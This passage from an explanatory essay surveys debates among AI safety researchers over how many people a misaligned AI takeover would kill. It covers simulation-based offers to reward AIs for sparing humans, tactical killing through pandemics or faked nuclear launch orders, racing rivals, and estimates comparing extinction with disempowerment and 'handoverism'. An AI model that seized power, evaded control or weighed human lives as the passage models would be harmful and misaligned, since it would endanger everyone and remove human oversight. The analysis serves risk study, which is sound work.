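Matolcsi and Greenblatt reply that history is more sensitive to chance than this. Whether Soares was ever born depended on small accidents decades ago. If his work improves humanity's prospects by even one part in ten billion, then the chance of success, counted from before his birth, can't be much lower than that. This is a good argument against the figure of 75 coin flips, at least for branches that split off that long ago, and Soares agrees that such branches have far better odds. But at one success in ten billion, the survivors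 would still have to give up a sixth of everything they had to cover a month's delay, and Greenblatt admits that such odds would make trade difficult.

Soares adds that people in branches that split off long ago would feel less attached to us and have many more failed worlds to rescue. Matolcsi answers that there would also be more successful branches to share the work of rescuing them, so only the ratio of failed to successful branches matters. He also sees no reason to count only branches of our own history, since any civilisation similar enough to ours might think of the same plan, including one much better at alignment.

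Greenblatt would widen the group further, to include all evolved life. He guesses that evolved species might control half of all resources, and thinks that even a thousandth could be enough to secure the survival of species that lose control to their AIs. Soares compares this to an insurance pool and expects that members would have to contribute a lot, because if alignment is hard for one species, it is probably hard for the others too. The members might also prefer to recreate the victims in simulations instead of trading with the AI.

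The survivors also need to know which AI to reward. Soares points out that misaligned AIs might want many different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks, so survivors would struggle to guess which of them had destroyed a particular world. Matolcsi replies that they don't have to guess, because each simulation produces an AI with its own goals and the survivors reward it with whatever it wants. Soares thought they would still waste most of their rewards on AIs unlike any that really existed, but he withdrew this objection after the two discussed a bet on it. The survivors could, for instance, look for real aliens in their own territory who were about to build a misaligned AI, and test that AI.

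### Whether they would want to

Even survivors with enough resources to make the trade might have better uses for them. Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two universes half its size, so moving resources between worlds would waste some of their value. Someone who wanted as much happiness as possible wouldn't trade ten planets in one world for one planet in another. Another commenter would rather build a second Earth in the successful world, which seems much easier than ransoming the first.

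Matolcsi agrees that the deal is bad by strict utilitarian standards, but most people aren't strict utilitarians. He would take the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks a small minority who felt the same could supply all the resources it needs. He also finds it odd to warn parents that AI will kill their children while refusing to spend a billionth of the future's resources on preventing it.

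But Matolcsi is promising on behalf of a future self who will already be safe, like the hitchhiker who has reached town. A commenter compares this to a child vowing to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult probably would keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth on action figures, and he is asking for no more than that. The commenter replies that a tiny share may not seem trivial to people who value their last galaxy as much as their first. The AI would have to judge whether people it had never met would keep the promise.

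The AI would also have to consider who else might be running simulations. A misaligned AI that had already won could simulate young AIs too, and reward them for ignoring humans. Matolcsi doubts that it would offer more than humanity, because most of the resources would go to the reward, and an AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't give up ten planets to save one. He admits that an AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that it ignored them all. It might also not take the idea of simulations seriously.

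Soares argues that Matolcsi's plan to create copies of an AI and reward only the obedient ones amounts to a threat if the AI cares only about its own experiences, and that a rational agent doesn't give in to threats. Matolcsi answers that even the disobedient copies would be glad to have existed, since he would let them go on running. That makes his plan much closer to an offer than a threat, at least for AIs that would otherwise never have existed.

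Although Soares gave up one of his objections, he still thinks the simulations add nothing. Under the plan, the payers hide and give two stars to an AI that left one to its creators. Soares argues that they could instead introduce themselves, buy the creators from the AI for one star and give the creators the other, so he sees the plan as a complicated version of selling people to aliens. He now accepts that an appreciable share of the buyers might be honouring an agreement to rescue one another, but he expects others to want humans for their own reasons, which would lead to a strange future rather than a good one.

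## Why people might die even if the AI cares a little, and estimates of how many

An AI could still kill billions of people even if it cared about them slightly or hoped to get something in return for keeping them alive. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano listed the ways he thought this was most likely to happen. AIs at war with one another might have to grow quickly, or take what people need, to win. A weak AI might kill many people while taking over. An AI might also want something that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth itself into a giant datacentre. Christiano thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources because it didn't care about people at all.

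In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt groups the deaths by cause: the takeover itself, the industrial expansion that follows, and AIs that actively want people dead or changed into somebody else. A slight motive to spare people mainly reduces deaths from industrial expansion. Even there it fails if the AI is in a hurry, is racing against rivals, or never acts on the motive.

### Whether killing people helps an AI win

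Soares expects an AI to kill people partly because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. Shulman answers that guarding people would take very little energy, which is convincing if the AI has had time to build up its infrastructure. The guards would be copies of the machines and software the AI already used everywhere else, and they could also run the survivors' habitat.

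But guards that use few resources also have to be reliable. Suppose an AI values human survival at a thousandth of everything it could own. If leaving people alive adds more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, it does better by killing them. A commenter who makes this argument points out that people escape even from prisons, where the guards control almost everything the prisoners can touch. An AI that valued human survival at only a billionth would need the added risk to be below one in a billion. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below that level by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

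An AI that had only just taken over would be in a worse position. Another commenter imagines one that can process 10¹⁶ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in six months. If it had to watch eight billion people, it could spend about five tokens per person per minute. That is roughly four words, while people in an ordinary conversation speak well over a hundred. The AI might watch only the most dangerous tenth of humanity. It could also concentrate on computer chips, since nobody can build a rival superintelligence without a great many of them. Neither measure would stop sabotage or a missile launch.

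In the comments on his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he found one argument about AI takeover moderately persuasive, which is that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for whoever is seizing power, and he thinks this applies to AIs too.

Several critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI doesn't. Greenblatt answers that some countries get most of their wealth from minerals, so their rulers need very few citizens. A critic points out that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that regimes that kill even a few thousand people can face sanctions. An AI that could supply itself wouldn't face that pressure from buyers.

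The critics are right that an AI would lack some of the reasons human plotters have for restraint, but they haven't shown that mass killing would improve its chances. A massacre would turn bystanders into enemies, which is a problem for an AI that could still lose a war. Greenblatt also questions how much an AI would gain from each additional death. If a pandemic that killed 30% of people had already paralysed armies and governments, raising the toll to 90% might gain the AI little. Tactical killing is therefore a better explanation for billions of deaths than for extinction.

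Greenblatt expects a larger share of people to die if the AI is weaker, because it would find it harder to make victory nearly certain without killing them. One of his critics goes further, arguing that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Once there were enough robots, releasing a killer virus would simplify every later step of its plan. On this view, only an AI that became overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly could safely leave people alone, and the critic notes that Greenblatt is among those who find such a sudden rise least plausible.

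An AI can also be too weak to kill most people. If it still depends on human workers, as Sable did during its pandemic, killing most of them would cripple it. People are in the greatest danger when the AI no longer needs them but they can still threaten it. An AI that people trust, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, can avoid the risk of attacking at that stage by waiting until it is stronger, but one that people have caught plotting against them can't.

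The number of AIs also matters. Greenblatt argues that even if a particular rogue AI would gain nothing from mass deaths, another in a different position might. If each of ten rogue AIs had an independent 10% chance of being in a position where a pandemic would help it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was in that position. Some takeover attempts would fail and still kill a great many people. Precautions against pandemics could therefore save lives even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

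One commenter worries most about nuclear weapons. An AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking launch orders, as long as it had enough robots, power and factories to rebuild afterwards. If several AIs were planning takeovers, each would have a reason to act first, and an AI that expected to lose by waiting would be more willing to try a risky plan. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would directly kill fewer than a billion people and that total deaths would probably stay below a quarter of humanity. The commenter, who had expected far more deaths, accepted that their information was out of date.

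### Rivals and deadlines

Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Such a conflict could make an AI's slight preference for sparing people useless. For example, two AIs might each own half of the world's industry, which doubles every month. If one stops growing for a month to move people to safety, it ends up with a third of the industry and its rival with two-thirds. If they then divide the universe in the same proportion, it gets a third less than it would have without the pause. If both had paused, each would have lost only about one part in 60 billion.

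Faster growth makes it easier for a single AI to spare people, because the delay is shorter, but harder for an AI racing a rival. If industry doubles every three days, an AI that pauses for a month while its rival keeps growing ends up with about a thousandth of the total, and it would have to care about people enormously to accept that.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Even if there were several, they might reach an agreement. A commenter on his essay says they could agree to divide the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another commenter compares them to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still took over other people's countries.

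An agreement between AIs could also save people, if at least one of the AIs cared about them. That AI could ask for a month's pause and give the others a tiny share of its territory in return. The danger is greatest if the AIs can't trust one another to keep such a deal, because each then has to keep building while people die.

An impatient AI may kill people even if it has no rivals. Suppose it discounts whatever it gets by a fraction *r* for each year it has to wait. A delay of *t* years then loses it roughly *rt* of the total value. At 5% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a month's delay loses it about 0.4%. This is 250 million times what it would lose over the same month from galaxies slipping out of reach. An AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people would not accept that loss to spare them.

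Greenblatt's example of dangerous impatience is an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of the value it could gain by waiting a month. At a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, it would already lose a millionth, so a slight preference for sparing people could fail to protect them even if the AI isn't impatient by human standards. But he adds that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. At 5% a year, an AI that spends five years preparing to seize power loses more than a fifth of the value, so it might prefer a deal that gives it less but sooner.

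An AI in a hurry could shorten the delay by building at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then pausing only while it moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month if the AI's industry were growing fast. Scanning people's brains might not be much quicker, since the AI would have to round everyone up for that too.

### Neglect and unwelcome attention

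A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano says most societies would gladly spend far more than that on many things, including respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist and treating fictional characters well. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy.

However, people often fail to do things they would gladly pay $100 for. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are almost always bad at very small, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work. If a government decided to spend $100 on something, the first meeting about it would cost more than that. An AI might similarly want people to survive but never get round to arranging it. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, because an AI already managing a huge industrial expansion could probably handle a small extra task. Neglect is harder to dismiss because the AI would have to save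 people in the first months, when it would be busiest and have the fewest resources.

An AI's slight concern for people could also lead it to treat them badly, if its other preferences distorted that concern. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that absorbed preferences from its training text would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something made it favour what humans speak well of.

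A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that if tiny preferences decide what happens to the Earth, an AI might also have a tiny preference for making it beautiful, filling it with intelligent life or having as many law-abiding inhabitants as possible. Thoroughly pursuing any of these could kill everyone. Greenblatt replies that an AI could keep people alive with fairly few resources even if it did something destructive to the Earth. This works for preferences about the planet, because the AI can satisfy them and move the people elsewhere. It doesn't work for preferences about the people themselves, such as dislike, which Christiano includes in his list.

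People might also die if the AI cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about humans. It couldn't just build shelters for people. It would have to untangle or preserve whole ecosystems, which would take longer. Greenblatt thinks an AI would more naturally care most about humans. Even if it didn't, he estimates that preserving the entire Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so people would die for this reason only if the AI cared extremely little.

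### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt combines these causes to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and every number in them is a personal judgement. He originally wrote them to argue that the death toll would be higher than somebody else thought.

He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough to save them. That leaves a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He also sees a 30% chance that the motive is large (worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources), which would overcome most obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, and the chance of safety rises to 72%.

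The remaining 28% falls to about 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. This is his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and it includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He then adds the other two causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
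| Active preferences about people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. (If the three causes were independent, the total would be about 22%, because some cases would overlap.) He estimates that in the other 75% of cases, 35% of people die on average. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

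He doesn't derive the 35%, but it fits his other numbers. They imply that if humanity survives, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover kills about 21%. A person would have a 0.84 × 0.79 = 66% chance of surviving both, so about a third of people would die, before counting deaths from hostile preferences.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. Greenblatt says that everyone would die if an all-powerful AI had no motive to keep people alive, so the 15% of cases without a motive contribute 15 percentage points to both totals. That leaves 10 points of extinction and 35 points of expected deaths for the cases with a motive, which works out at a 12% chance of extinction and 41% expected deaths in those cases. If *m* is the chance that the AI has a motive, then

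chance of extinction = (1 − *m*) + 0.12*m*

expected deaths = (1 − *m*) + 0.41*m*

| Chance that the AI has a motive to spare people | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 41% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 15% | 87% | 91% |

The last row is close to the view of a commenter who puts the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. Most of the gap between this commenter and Greenblatt comes from their disagreement over that chance. Even if every AI cared a little, as in the first row, about two in five people would die on average, mostly during the takeover.

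If the takeover killed half of humanity on average instead of a quarter, with the same 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would stay at 25% but expected deaths would rise to about two-thirds of humanity.

The 85% may be too high. Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons and about a 75% chance that trade would give it enough incentive. If these were independent, the AI would have at least one of the two motives 84% of the time. But the 75% assumes that the AI cares about trade with agents it can't contact and that nobody pays it more to do something else. If there were only a 50% chance that both conditions held, the combined figure would fall to about 59%, and the chance of extinction would be nearly half. Greenblatt also accepts that the two motives are linked. If humans, after reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans,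 that would be evidence against both AIs being kind and agents elsewhere being willing to pay for humans to be spared.

During the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and his estimate of the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. He said much of this change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If the 25% figure also refers only to industrial expansion, adding the other two causes brings the total chance of extinction to about a third.

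### How other estimates compare

Other published figures are often answers to different questions. In the table, AGI means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025) is an informal poll on an effective altruism forum, and the 2026 survey covers 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
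| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AI takeover | 50% chance that over 99% of people die, including a 33% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, revising his 2023 figures | AI takeover | 40% chance that over half die, 20% chance that over 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | 50% expected deaths, 25% chance of extinction |
| A critic of Greenblatt, 2026 | AI takeover | 89% expected deaths |
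| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Someone builds AGI | Median of 15% for mass deaths, and 15% for disempowerment without them |
| Survey of 59 meeting attendees, 2026 | Nothing | Median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

Christiano and Greenblatt both give a figure of 50%, but for different quantities. Christiano's is the probability that billions die, and two billion deaths would count even though that is only a quarter of humanity. Greenblatt's is the average share of people killed, across outcomes ranging from a nearly bloodless takeover to extinction.

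Greenblatt's estimates have changed a lot. In the discussion where he gave a 50% chance that over 99% of people would die, he soon said he felt closer to a third that day, and he later lowered it to 20%. His 2025 estimate of 25% for extinction is higher, even though extinction is a narrower outcome. Different definitions may explain part of the difference. In 2023 he didn't count people as killed if the AI froze their brains and revived them later, but in 2025 he counted people as dead if the AI uploaded them against their considered wishes.

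The critic who arrives at 89% thinks that outcomes between very few deaths and extinction are unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or force it to exterminate them. Once hospitals, power grids and armies collapse, deaths can rise quickly. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies, since today's AIs often seem confused or irrational when they defy people.

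The comparison with air crashes leaves out the AI's ability to choose. A crash hits everyone on board, but an AI can stop killing once it has won, as U3 does in Clymer's story after 97% of people are dead. An AI confused enough to ignore its own interests might also be too confused to take over. The argument about resistance is stronger, because the possibility of resistance gives even an AI that slightly prefers to spare people a reason to kill them.

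The 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. Overall, the critic assigns a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny population in something like a zoo, 8% to between 1% and 99% of people dying, and 63% to fewer than 1% dying. If only the first two groups count as takeovers, and half of humanity dies on average in the second, expected deaths in a takeover are (29 + 4) / 37, or 89% of humanity. If takeovers in which fewer than 1% die made up ten points of that 63%, counting them too would lower the figure to 70%.

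*Quick polls on AGI doom* is unusual in asking about mass deaths and bloodless disempowerment separately. Its two medians suggest that people might die in large numbers in about half of the bad outcomes, which is close to Christiano's estimate. But only 12 people answered the question about mass deaths, and medians from different questions aren't necessarily consistent with each other. Respondents also disagreed about what "doom" means. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a question about its meaning didn't count disempowerment. One respondent who did count it gave disempowerment a 60% chance and mass deaths a much lower one, so that person's chance of "doom" would be much lower under the majority's definition.

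The 2026 survey combines extinction with disempowerment, so its median of 25% doesn't show how many people the respondents expected to die. The survey also covers causes other than AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people who already shared many of the same views.

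Greenblatt's figures assume an AI takeover, so we need to multiply them by the chance of one before comparing them with forecasts that don't. A commenter on the survey put that chance at about 35% within ten years and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, these views imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction and expected deaths of about 17% of humanity from a takeover in that decade, although some of the deaths could come long afterward.

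## How much the difference between extinction and disempowerment matters

Two people could accept all of Greenblatt's estimates and still disagree about how much comfort to take from a low chance of extinction. Whether a takeover ends in extinction or disempowerment matters far more to someone who thinks survival without power would be tolerable than to someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as death.

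### Counting resources or counting people

Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the resources that somebody uses well. If an AI leaves humanity a billionth of the cosmic endowment and does nothing worthwhile with the rest, 99.9999999% of the future's potential value is lost, compared with 100% if everyone dies. That billionth is about 10¹³ stars, or more than 1,000 for each person now alive. Yet on this view, making a victorious AI kind enough to spare everyone would do only as much good as lowering the chance of a takeover by one in a billion.

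The AI's own civilisation might be worth something, for example if the AI created large numbers of beings who lived well. But that would add about the same amount to both endings, so the gap between them would still be about a billionth. Whether the AI did anything valuable with its galaxies would matter far more than whether any humans survived.

On this view, a permanent ban on superintelligence would be worse than comfortable disempowerment, which is awkward for people who want such a ban. A humanity that governed itself but never left the solar system would have one star out of roughly 10²², while a comfortably disempowered humanity would have 10¹³, or about a billionth of the total.

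Suppose instead that only the people now alive count, so the galaxies don't matter. The difference between extinction and a bloodless takeover followed by comfortable disempowerment is then about eight billion lives.

On this view a takeover could even look attractive. If survivors lived in comfort for 1,000 years, a takeover with a 50% chance of killing everyone would give each person an average of 500 more years. Someone who otherwise expects to live another 40 years would gain on average unless the chance of death was 96% or higher. Few people would take such a gamble with their children's lives, but in a 2023 discussion with Christiano, a commenter worried that a 50% chance of extinction might not sound so bad to people who compared it with halting AI indefinitely and probably dying of old age.

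### Views in between

Someone can care about how many resources humanity has without thinking that twice as many are twice as good. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of stars humanity has makes the future better by the same amount. Going from one star to 10²² takes 22 such increases. If humanity kept only a billionth of those stars, it would have 10¹³, which is 13 increases. It would lose about 40% of the possible gain, rather than practically all of it as it would if value were proportional to the number of stars. Extinction and disempowerment would then be very different, even for someone who cares about the distant future.

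Other people value self-government for its own sake. They would count what Bales calls disenfranchisement as a loss even if everyone were happy, and more galaxies would not make up for it. This can reverse the resource view's ranking, because they would prefer a humanity that ruled itself on one planet to one spread across several galaxies under an AI's management.

The two best-known AI companies publicly endorse something like this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing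 human control over to AI* (2026). None of the three says in these statements how many lives self-government is worth, and anyone who values both would need to know that to compare extinction with disempowerment.

The same commenter argued that a 95% chance of misaligned AI killing everyone should be almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. Christiano replied with a rough estimate that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of dying.

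We can work out what this implies about the value of control. Let *c* be how alarming it is to lose control and survive, and *d* how much more alarming it is to die as well. If alarm rises in proportion to the chance of death, then

(*c* + 0.5*d*) / (*c* + 0.9*d*) = 0.7, which gives *c* ≈ 0.43*d*.

Losing control and surviving would therefore be about 30% as alarming as losing control and dying. Someone who cared only about deaths would have said 56% instead of Christiano's 70%, and someone who cared only about control would have said 100%. Christiano's figure was a quick judgement, but it falls between the two and is somewhat closer to the first.

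### Whether it should change what anyone does

Christiano added that the exact ratio makes little practical difference. He thought that even if the lower risk were only half as alarming, people differ much more than that in whether they really believe a takeover could happen. Another participant compared the risk to a flood. Someone who hears that their house may flood this week will take precautions whether the chance is 30% or 80%, and won't do twice as much work if the chance doubles. A third thought a 50% chance of death might motivate people more than a 90% chance, because they would have more hope of changing the outcome.

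In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt likewise says that on typical worldviews, people should probably act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. To see why, suppose a takeover has a 20% chance of happening, and either kills everyone or kills nobody and leaves people a billionth of the endowment.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Share of the endowment lost, on average | Deaths, on average |
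|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 160 million |
| 90% | 20% | 1.44 billion |

Greenblatt is right if we count resources, since the loss is the same in both rows to within a billionth, but the second row is nine times as bad if we count people. Even the death toll in the first row is about twice that of the Second World War, which is reason enough to work hard on preventing a takeover.

The difference matters more when people choose what kind of work to do. Training an AI to be very slightly kind, or promising to reward AIs that spare their creators, as Matolcsi proposes, might save everyone alive without preventing a takeover. Someone who judges outcomes by how many people survive could value this work at eight billion lives, while someone who judges them by the resources humanity keeps would see almost no value in it. They would also disagree about how long to delay AI, since a delay that makes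 a takeover less likely also means more people die of old age.

### Whether it is honest to say that everyone will die

People who measure the harm of a takeover by the resources humanity loses may still be tempted to talk about death, because it frightens listeners more than losing galaxies does. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman argues that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. He points out that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that they would almost certainly all die, and that many people took Soares to be saying the same.

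Shulman thinks people may well survive. If so, he says, telling them they will almost certainly be killed is deceptive, because it could scare them into worrying about AI more than their own values would justify. He compares it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares says he cares much more about the endowment than about how humanity is defeated. Shulman thinks this gives Soares a particular duty to check the claim about death, since a persuasive claim is easy to leave unexamined.

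Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said he hadn't thought about survival in great depth because he was focused on making the future of the universe wonderful, but that he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue that didn't involve something he would squarely call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He considered various "exotic afterlives" plausible, such as aliens restoring people from records, though he didn't think he had to mention them. He pointed out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without bringing it up.

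He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Many say they do when asked, but he guessed they would change their minds on reflection. This is a weak defence against a charge of deception, because a warning has to be honest by the standards its audience holds now, whatever they might value later.

Shulman accepted the clarification and said that in that case he disagreed with Soares about the facts. He expected that an AI could give people a small share of resources with very little sacrifice, and without confining them to one solar system or to old technology. The dispute had moved from honesty to how likely survival is. If Soares sincerely thinks survival is very unlikely, he isn't lying when he says so, though he may be wrong. But he had admitted to giving the question limited attention, which is a reason to state his conclusion less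 confidently.

In a separate exchange with Christiano, Soares said most people he meets doubt that an upload would really be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and somebody later ran a copy of their brain. But he was "somewhat persuaded" that never mentioning such possibilities could mislead people. He considered adding a footnote wherever he wrote that he expects everyone to die, to say he doesn't necessarily rule out somebody running a simulation of them later. He said he didn't find this very comforting.

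The footnote would have covered stored minds, as many people would regard being stored this way as death, but not Shulman's main example, in which the AI keeps living people in something like a retirement home. To address that example, Soares would have had to say how likely he thought people's bodies were to survive, and why others put the chance much higher.

Christiano objected to the simple message because he thought it was wrong, not because he found it too alarming. He considers a 50% chance of death practically as frightening as 95% and much easier to defend. He thinks people who insist on near-certain death gain little and get drawn into arguments where they look unreasonable. Soares replied that he doesn't try to argue new audiences into near-certainty. In a half-hour talk, he usually tries to convince people that there is more than a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe within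 20 years.

A warning can also mislead people by making survival sound too pleasant. The commenter who argued with Christiano about alarm noted that he had said so much about kindness that readers might expect long, happy lives in a small utopia if the AI didn't kill everyone. Christiano answered that survival and kindness don't always go together, since people might survive because of a bargain, and an AI might have other preferences about them that outweighed its kindness. Another participant explained why the two had misunderstood each other. If half the outcomes are extinction and the rest are merely something else, the risk is obviously unacceptable, but if the rest are utopia, it matters a great deal whether the odds of extinction are one to one or twenty to one.

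### How both sides slide between claims

Nesov points out in *Levels of Doom* that an argument against expecting extinction may not count against disempowerment. The arguments that an AI might care slightly about people, or might keep them as something to trade, are all of this kind. They give people reason to hope they will survive, but almost no reason to expect that humanity will decide its own future.

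Nesov compares the retreat from extinction to the broader claim of existential risk with a motte and bailey, in which someone swaps a bold claim for one that is easier to defend. Nesov thinks the retreat is a mistake, because some people don't consider disempowerment bad, and some doubt that even a good future could avoid it. On this view, people who want to warn about extinction should keep arguing about extinction.

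The opposite slide begins with a successionist, someone who values superintelligence for its own sake and hopes it will succeed humanity. This person may talk in public about abundance and stability while regarding disempowerment, or even some risk of extinction, as beside the point. Objecting that extinction would be terrible then does little to persuade them, because they think extinction is fairly unlikely and human survival was never their main concern.

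Optimists and pessimists can both retreat to predicting the same future, in which people live comfortably under AI rule. Optimists can say that humanity will be fine and merely lose power, while pessimists can say that it is doomed to lose power forever. One participant in a related discussion suggests testing arguments by assuming that disempowerment is impossible. People who hope humanity survives would then have to show that it can keep control, and people who doubt that AIs would share the universe with a powerless species would have to say openly that they expect extinction.

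### Disempowerment as an acceptable outcome

In autumn 2026, this became a public argument under the name "handoverism", the view that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, describes a conversation with a developer at a large AI company. He told her he didn't prefer permanent disempowerment but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that nobody could now stop it from being built. He still considered disempowerment much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo found this way of thinking common in the city.

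His attitude matches what Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls a "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. But some do think it is good. Teslo cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let an AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

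A handover of this kind isn't an AI takeover, because the AI is aligned and at least some people have invited it to rule. It would still be permanent disempowerment if people could never take the power back. The difference between a handover and a takeover is crucial to anyone who judges a future by how well its resources are used. An aligned AI might use the whole endowment well, so a handover could be one of the best possible futures, whereas a misaligned AI would waste nearly everything. People who value self-government would still count both as serious losses.

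Teslo's objections are mostly about self-government. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another, and she doubts that anybody could establish that the AI was benevolent. That doubt should also worry the people who count resources, because if they were wrong about the AI's goals, they would have given a misaligned AI everything it could have won by force.

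Émile Torres, a critic of the ideologies behind much AI research, makes a more practical objection in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (October 2026). Torres argues that advocates of AI rule haven't thought deeply about how the transition would happen when practically nobody wants it. In Torres's view, a tiny, powerful community would be building a future for everyone else instead of with them. The essay's targets include *AI 2040*, a proposal by Kokotajlo and others in which people willingly hand power to trustworthy AIs, and Alexander, who had written that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Someone who counts resources would have to reach a similar conclusion to Alexander's.

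Torres and Teslo also discuss people who seem willing to see humanity replaced altogether, for whom neither extinction nor disempowerment need be a catastrophe. In October 2026, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, and many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Teslo says she has overheard people call human extinction acceptable if something better took our place, though she doesn't think the view is popular.

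Nobody has reliably measured how many people in the field favour a handover. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), cites Teslo's estimate of 30–40% of the AI safety community. Mills, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with discussions inside the company. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Williams thinks it is still reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's earlier writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

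Rejecting a handover is easier than finding an alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), Mowshowitz says that every other plan he has seen, except not building superintelligent AIs, involves something worse or would be too unstable to last. If he is right, a company can't consistently promise both superintelligence and lasting human control.

Surveys support Torres's claim that AI rule is unpopular, but not the claim that almost everyone on Earth opposes it. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures AI companies describe as success. In the survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The remaining four in ten or so accepted such a world or weren't sure. Fortune's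 *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control.

These answers also complicate the dispute between Shulman and Soares. Most respondents objected to futures in which nobody had killed them, so they seem to care about more than their families' survival. But they objected to AI rule over human affairs, and there is no sign that they minded losing distant galaxies. The pollsters also didn't ask how much risk of death people would accept to stay in charge.

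### What an ending leads readers to fear or overlook

No one seems to have published an experiment in which different groups read the same takeover story with different endings. The evidence on readers is mostly individual reactions and surveys about AI in general.

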